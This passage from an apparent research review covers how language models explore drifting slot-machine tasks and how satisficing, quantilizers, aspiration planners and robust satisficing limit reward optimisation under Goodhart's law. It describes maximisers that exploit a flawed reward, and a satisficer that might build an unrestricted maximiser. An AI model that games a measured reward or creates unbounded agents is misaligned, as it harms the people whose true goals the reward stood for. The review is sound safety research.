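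The models did explore this way in a simpler task with two machines, stable payoffs and games of only ten rounds. People valued a point of uncertainty at 1.1 in that task, and the values for all the models that thought were also positive, from 0.1 to 3.6. The models seem able to look for information at the start of a game, but when payoffs drift they fail to treat old information as out of date.

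The results for UCB support this reading. UCB has the most negative value in the table despite its bonus for uncertainty. It treats payoffs as stable, so the bonus for a neglected machine grows much more slowly than the real uncertainty about that machine. Two other standard algorithms that treat payoffs as stable also had negative values. So a negative value need not mean that a model dislikes the unknown, because slow averaging can also produce one when the researcher's analysis accounts for drift. The models' prompt described only "uncertain rewards over time" and did not mention drift, so treating the payoffs as stable was not unreasonable.

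Repetition explains the thinking models' results less well. People had a clear tendency to play the same machine again, worth 5.5 points, while most of the thinking models had almost none or a slight tendency to switch. Without thinking, some models do look repetitive. Adding uncertainty to the choice model raised the typical probability it gave to GPT-4o-mini's actual choices from 36 to 94 percent, but raised the figure for people's choices only from 52 to 53 percent. GPT-4o-mini evidently kept to the machine it knew best, which was usually the one it had just played, so for this model avoiding uncertainty and repeating the last choice are nearly the same.

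The human result is less certain than it appears in the table. When Zhang and colleagues left repetition out of the choice model, the estimated value people attached to uncertainty fell from 0.88 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. This makes it unclear whether people sought out uncertain machines at all, although the models' values remained well below zero.

Models that neglect old options can still match people's regret because drift also affects the machine they are playing. They switch when its payoff falls below what they previously got from another machine. They miss improvements in other machines but also waste fewer rounds on random tries, and in this task the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. If one neglected machine had suddenly become much better while the others stayed the same, the models would probably have lost more than people did.

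### Thinking helps more with using evidence than with finding it

Choosing well after a hidden change requires two skills, collecting fresh evidence and drawing the right conclusion from it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured these skills separately in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*. In their game, one of four buttons lit up red 90 percent of the time and the other three did so 50 percent of the time. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the 90 percent button. Up to three buttons were unavailable in each round, so the player could not follow a fixed plan.

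People named the right button in about 61 percent of games, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. To find out where players went wrong, the researchers calculated how often each would have succeeded with the same evidence but perfect reasoning about it. Any remaining gap between that success rate and a near-optimal player's had to come from pressing the wrong buttons. Longer reasoning greatly improved the models' use of evidence, making some better at it than people, but improved their choice of buttons only a little. The most successful quarter of the participants chose their buttons considerably better than any model.

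Nothing changed during these games, but hidden changes require the two skills to different degrees. When A's payoff falls, a model that has been choosing A only has to interpret what it sees, but when only B's payoff rises, it has to try B before it can detect the change. Longer reasoning should therefore help models more after losses than after missed gains.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues can't test this, because the two planets' odds always changed together and every change eventually showed up in the results of the planet the model was already choosing. The drifting task mixes visible and invisible changes. A language-model version of Shor's second treatment, in which a settled player saw no change, would separate them.

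Reasoning also takes time and money. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploring and exploiting as separate tasks. They found reasoning models the most promising at exploiting, which means choosing well from the evidence at hand, but judged them too slow or too expensive for many practical uses. A company that turns reasoning off to save money may get behaviour closer to the "answer only" rows above.

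### Newer models and real work

These results all come from particular model versions. Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests between March and August 2025, and the models in the reversal task date from late 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since, and none of the experiments included a model released after mid-2026. Even for a single model, results depend heavily on test conditions, since Gemini 2.0 Flash more than halved its regret just by thinking before it answered. Wang and colleagues allowed only one-letter answers, and their three models might have responded to reversals quite differently with room to reason.

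The tasks are also very different from the work that companies give to AI agents. Suppose an agent regularly uses one of two search tools. If its usual tool breaks, the agent often gets an error message that identifies the fault, which is much more informative than a lower payoff. If the other tool improves, the results from the usual tool look the same as before, as they do in a slot-machine task, but the agent may be able to learn of the change from the other tool's release notes. Results in such work are also rarely a single number, so the agent may have to judge for itself whether a search went well. If it accepts mediocre results as good, it can miss a decline that a numerical payoff would have made obvious.

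## Does aiming for a target serve an agent better than maximising when rewards shift?

Aiming for a target can be safer than maximising when the measured reward no longer matches what the designers want. When the reward is accurate, a target mostly makes an agent miss improvements. A hidden change can create either situation, and the agent often cannot tell which from its payoffs.

Suppose B's measured payoff rises from 40 to 80 in the running example while A still yields 60. If the improvement is real, a maximiser that finds it gains 20 per choice, and a satisfied agent misses out. If the measurement is faulty and B is still worth only 40, the maximiser loses 20 per choice by moving to B, which the satisfied agent avoids by staying with A. With these numbers, ignoring the rise is better on average only if a fault is more likely than a real improvement.

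### The argument for stopping at a target

The argument has three premises: the measured reward may differ from what people want, a hard maximiser picks the actions where the two differ most, and an agent that stops at a target optimises the measured reward less strongly.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the first two. A language model produces three possible answers with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward counts quality for 60 percent and an irrelevant feature for 40 percent, and the rare third answer scores very high on that feature. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks sensible on the two common answers because the better one gets a higher reward, but a maximiser always picks the third answer, which lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.40.

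This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people or machines optimise it. The damage depends on how large the errors in the measure can be. In a simulation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), an optimiser chose the candidate with the highest reward from up to 65,536. Each reward was the sum of a true value, with a standard deviation of 2, and an independent error. When the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's true value kept rising with the number of candidates. If the true values are also normal, they make up four fifths of the winner's reward on average, however many candidates there are. When the errors followed a Lévy distribution, in which enormous values are fairly common, the winner was no better than a random pick.

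Hard maximising is sometimes harmless, but it can be unsafe even when the reward closely matches the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) estimates how selective one can be when large errors are common. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, restricting the choice to less than the top 49 percent of candidates can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14 percent, and picking safely from the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

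*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that designers cannot know in advance which kind of error they face, because they cannot write down the true goal and compare it with the measure. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. But the same ignorance makes it hard to decide where to set that limit.

A target is one such limit. Suppose an agent draws answers from the language model until one earns at least 0.6. It picks the first answer 96 percent of the time and the third 4 percent, for an average quality of 0.88, which is better than both the maximiser and the untouched model. With a target of 0.63, only the third answer qualifies, so the agent behaves like the maximiser. The result also depends on search order, because an agent that looks at the highest-scoring answers first picks the third even with a target of 0.6.

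*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions a related objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. A very capable agent that needs to earn a certain amount could do so by creating a second agent that earns as much as possible. The target limits how much reward the agent needs, but doesn't restrict how the agent gets it.

### What a hidden change does to a target

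A target of 0.6 worked well in the example because it lay between the right rewards. The table shows what happens if the grader raises or lowers every reward by the same amount while the quality of the answers stays the same.

| Change in every reward | Answers that reach 0.6 | Average quality of the agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | First and third | 0.88 |
| +0.15 | All three | 0.74 |
| −0.03 | Third only | 0.40 |
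| −0.10 | None | It never stops searching |

When rewards rise, the agent now settles for the mediocre second answer. A small fall does more harm, since only the extreme answer still reaches the target. After a larger fall the agent searches forever, as the learner with a fixed aspiration did when A's payoff dropped to 30. A maximiser does badly here, but the shifts don't affect it, because it would pick the third answer in all four rows.

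A target that adjusts to experience can become reachable again after payoffs fall, but it can also make a slow decline hard to detect. Suppose option A's payoff falls by 0.1 per period and the target moves 10 percent of the way toward the latest payoff each period. The target then settles 1 point above the payoff, whether A yields 59 or 30. If the learner's probability of switching is 1 percent for each point of shortfall, it leaves A in only 1 percent of periods. With a target fixed at 60, it would leave in 30 percent of periods once A yielded 30.

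### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits optimisation without a fixed target. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by measured reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution (the top tenth if q = 0.1), and picks from that part at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

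Cutting the distribution to a fraction q raises the probability of each remaining action by a factor of 1/q, and no action gains more than that. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

With q = 0.1, the factor 1/q is ten. No other rule with the same guarantee can earn more measured reward. To keep every conceivable harm within this limit, a rule must give each action at most 1/q times its trusted probability. It earns the most measured reward by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability and working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one.

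The derivation uses neither the measured reward nor any knowledge of the costs, so the guarantee holds for whatever costs apply after a hidden change. Suppose the trusted distribution picks A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 ranks A higher. The quantilizer then always picks A. If B's payoff rises to 80 and the quantilizer keeps its old ranking, it loses 20 per choice. The trusted distribution loses 16 on average, so the quantilizer's loss is within the limit of 16/0.5 = 32. But the guarantee doesn't help it discover that B has improved.

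The guarantee also depends on how harmful the imitated actions are. MIRI's example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If ordinary trades cause an average of $1 of harm each, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that imitates ordinary traders causes at most $10 of harm per trade on average. If the market changes so that ordinary trades cause an average of $50 of harm, the limit rises to $500. The guarantee still holds, but it is no longer reassuring because the trusted actions have become unsafe.

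Repeated choices also weaken a quantilizer's limit on harm. Suppose harm occurs only if the agent takes a certain action on two days in a row, and that action has a 1 percent probability each day under the trusted distribution. Trusted behaviour then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses separately each day may take the action 10 percent of the time, which raises the chance of harm to 1 in 100. Ranking whole two-day plans would limit the increase to a factor of 10 instead of 100.

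Choosing q is difficult for the same reason that choosing a target is. The table shows several values of q applied to the language model's three answers.

| Fraction q | Chance of the third answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trusted distribution) | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

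As q is lowered, the average reward keeps rising, while quality peaks and then collapses. A designer who sees only the reward would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism in general terms, arguing that adjusting the setting seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the same limit when it improves itself or builds other agents.

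Unlike an agent with a fixed target, a quantilizer does not react when every reward rises or falls by the same amount, because the ranking stays the same. It would behave the same way in all four rows of the earlier table. A change that reorders the rewards affects it, but only within the top fraction of trusted behaviour.

Taking the best of N samples from a trusted distribution gives a similar guarantee, with N in place of 1/q, because the chance that a given action appears among the samples is at most N times its trusted probability. The largest searches in *Catastrophic Goodhart* used 65,536 samples, which makes the guarantee practically worthless.

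### Planning for an acceptable range

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed a planner that aims to keep its expected totals for one or more quantities within a chosen set. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The planner does not combine fruit and money into one score, and it treats getting more than ten pieces as missing the target.

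The planner needs a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. It uses this model to work out which expected totals it can still reach from any situation. At each step, it chooses probabilities for its actions and a smaller aspiration set for each action, so that the probability-weighted average of these sets stays within the current set. After acting, it observes the new situation and sets an aspiration for the remaining steps so that, averaged over everything that could have happened, the gains so far plus the remaining total stay within the original set. Since every step preserves the expected total, the plan meets the aspiration whenever the model is correct and the aspiration is achievable.

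Suppose such a planner makes ten choices between A and B and aims for an expected total between 480 and 520. It can reach any expected total from 400 to 600, so it might toss a coin each time, which gives an expected total of 500. If its first choice is A, it needs between 420 and 460 from the other nine.

A planner can meet an aspiration like this in many ways, and Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among them with safety in mind. For instance, it could prefer actions close to a default policy, or avoid situations from which the world could become very unpredictable. They advise against maximising any of these safety measures, since that could bring back the original problem. They also suggest looking for low variance, which matters because the guarantee covers only the average, and an even gamble between totals of 0 and 1,000 has an expected total of 500 but never produces that total.

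If the world model is out of date, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose A's payoff falls to 30 but the model still gives 60. The planner keeps choosing by coin toss and collects 350 on average, well below its target minimum of 480. If A's payoff instead rises to 80 and B's to 100, it collects 900 on average, far above its upper limit of 520. The published algorithm observes which situation follows each action but calculates the payoff from its model, so it would not detect either error.

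Subtracting the payoffs it actually receives would not be enough to fix this. After A's fall, such a planner would have about 105 after three choices instead of 150, so it would need at least 375 from the other seven. Still believing that A pays 60 and B pays 40, it would choose A at least 68 percent of the time, although A is now the worse action. The shortfall would make it choose A more often until it corrected its model.

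Dima and colleagues mention that a planner with an imperfect model may need to explore, and that a version of their method could learn the necessary values from experience. They did not test either idea on changing payoffs. Their main numerical experiments measured how much computation the planner needs.

### Robust satisficing

Instead of learning about a change, an agent can choose in advance an action that holds up well if its model turns out to be wrong. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, turned this idea into an optimisation problem. They write it for costs; for payoffs, it requires that

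target − expected payoff ≤ k × distance from the assumed model

for every probability distribution that could turn out to be the true one. The best decision is the one with the smallest k. This number, which they call fragility, is the largest shortfall per unit of departure from the model. Their main measure of distance, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average amount by which outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

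Suppose A yields 60 under the assumed conditions and loses 3 for each unit of departure from them. A third action, C, yields 50 and loses 0.5 per unit. Conditions can depart by up to 20 units, and the target is 45. A meets the target for departures of up to 5 units and C for up to 10. At 20 units, A yields nothing, which is 45 below the target, or 2.25 per unit of departure. C still yields 40, which is 5 below the target, or 0.25 per unit. An agent using robust satisficing therefore picks C, although A yields 10 more if the assumed conditions hold. With a target of 55, the agent picks A, because only A meets the target under the assumed conditions.

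In an earlier version by Schwartz and colleagues, the agent picks the decision that reaches the target under the widest range of conditions. The formula by Long and colleagues usually favours such decisions too, but it also limits how far the agent falls short when conditions are too bad for it to reach its target.

The optimizer's curse, as Smith and Winkler named it, is one reason to give up some expected payoff. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated payoff should expect to receive less than that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased and payoffs haven't changed. For example, if two actions both pay 50 on average and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the higher estimate averages 55.6, which is 5.6 more than either action pays on average.

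The more familiar alternative, robust optimisation, prepares for the worst case within a fixed distance of the model. Long and colleagues show how this can go wrong for a company that supplies several sites. Stock costs 1 per unit in advance and 2 in an emergency. If the company prepares only for a total demand that a single site could produce, it orders nothing in advance, because the demand might arise at a site where it has no stock. If all the sites then need stock, it pays the emergency price everywhere. With robust satisficing, the company instead spends the budget its target allows on some advance stock spread across the sites.

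Long and colleagues report that, in simulations of investment portfolios and supply networks, their method did better on new data than robust optimisation. These simulations test decisions based on limited data rather than an agent whose payoffs change while it acts. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* applies the same criterion to training neural networks to cope with new kinds of data, such as images with a different mix of categories. This is closer to a hidden change, but the networks classify data rather than choose actions for rewards.

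The method cannot detect a change. It makes one decision with the data it has, and if someone gives it new data after payoffs have fallen, there may be no decision that reaches the old target unless the user lowers it. Philosophers have also questioned the reasoning behind robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss whether it seems plausible only because people quietly assume probabilities they claim not to have. In the version by Long and colleagues, the measure of distance plays a similar role to these assumed probabilities, since it determines how much shortfall the agent tolerates under each kind of change.

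### Simulations with changing rewards

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested reference points in both stable and changing worlds. Their agents learned from

signal = w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expected reward) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration)

The expected reward is the agent's current estimate for the action it took. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration levels that earned the most reward. All the agents used Q-learning to maximise the signal, so none of them stopped at a target, and the simulations therefore test whether a reference point helps a maximiser.

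In the main task, an agent moved around a grid of 49 squares and earned 1 point for each step it spent on the square with food. In the stable version the food stayed in place for the agent's lifetime of 2,500 steps. In the changing version the lifetime was 5,000 steps, and the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps.

| Agent learns from | Total reward, stable | Total reward, food moves |
|---|---|---|
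| Reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Reward minus expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Reward minus aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Reward minus each of the two, added together | 2,067 | 2,846 |

The reward-only agent earned less in the changing world even though it had twice as much time. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values the food square at 100 after a long stay there. When the food disappears, this value falls by 0.1 percent per step with a step size of 0.1, so it takes almost 700 steps to halve. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 values the same square at 5. Each step without food counts as −0.95, so the value drops below zero after about 50 steps. The agent then leaves because squares it hasn't tried, which start at zero, have higher values.

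This advantage may have little to do with aspirations themselves. If the agent learns only from reward minus a fixed aspiration, the published learning rule gives exactly the same choices as learning from plain reward with higher starting values. For an aspiration of 0.95, every action would start at 95 instead of 0. The food square would still be worth 100, but the agent would leave once that value fell to 95. Dubey and colleagues report that optimistic starting values could not account for the benefit of aspirations, but with starting values this high the two agents make the same choices.

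In a second set of simulations, agents chose among ten options with noisy payoffs for 5,000 steps, and the researchers shuffled the payoffs halfway through. An agent with a fixed aspiration earned 4,561 on average, and the reward-only agent earned 4,191. The reward-only agent did best when it made 10 percent of its choices at random, but this reduced its total earnings by about 470, more than the difference of 370 between the two agents. The other agent needed no random choices because its aspiration led it to explore enough at the start. It also did better than UCB after the shuffle, though UCB had earned the most when payoffs were stable.

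When payoffs drifted at every step, the agent with a fixed aspiration earned 30,880, less than the reward-only agent's 32,220. An agent whose aspiration rose by 0.005 at every step earned the most, 34,609. A steadily rising aspiration lowers the estimate of the option in use but does not change the others. The estimate of an option that the agent has not tried for 1,000 steps therefore rises by about 5 points relative to that of the current option. This amounts to directed exploration, which a reward-maximising learner could also do without an aspiration.

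Dubey and colleagues found other drawbacks to aspirations. With an aspiration below zero, an agent can settle on squares without food and may never find any. With one that is too high, it learns to assign low values to everything it tries. In a larger grid, where reaching the food sent the agent back to a random square, one agent learned to value the squares it returned to so negatively that it came to avoid the food. In a simplified version, it took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Lowering its aspiration by 10 percent halfway through its lifetime raised its total from 132 to 145. When all ten options in the second task gave nearly the same reward, aspirations made no difference to how much reward agents collected.

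Nothing announced the changes to the agents in these simulations, but most of the changes were easy to notice. An agent on the food square saw its reward drop from 1 to 0, and shuffling the payoffs of ten options lowers the payoff of the previous best one 90 percent of the time. Only the test with drifting payoffs regularly improved options the agent was not using, and a fixed aspiration did worst there. The researchers also chose each aspiration by trying many levels in the same kind of changing world, which gave the agents information they would not have when facing an unexpected change.

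*Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025) uses a moving target for a different purpose, to make early training more stable. Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from the highest estimate in the next situation, so one overestimate can inflate many others. Sat-EnQ caps that next value slightly above the agent's recent returns. Four small networks learn with this cap, and a larger network learns to reproduce their average. Training then continues with ordinary maximising, without the cap.

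In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Sat-EnQ scored 354 on average over ten runs and never failed badly. A standard deep Q-network scored 249 and failed badly in half of its runs. When random actions replaced 10 percent of the agents' choices after training, Sat-EnQ kept 79 percent of its score and the standard network kept 63 percent. But in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm and gets no useful feedback until it succeeds, Sat-EnQ failed in every run, while the standard network succeeded in 95 percent. Çiftçi attributes this to the cautious updates, which prevented the exploration needed to find a rare reward.

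None of these tests changed the payoffs, so they provide no direct evidence about hidden changes. The text describes a penalty that keeps estimates below the cap, but the penalty in the published formula pushes low estimates up towards it, so it is unclear which version produced the results. If payoffs rose during the first phase, the cap could delay learning. With the reported setting, the cap moves only 1 percent of the way towards each new return, so it would take about 69 episodes to cover half of the rise.
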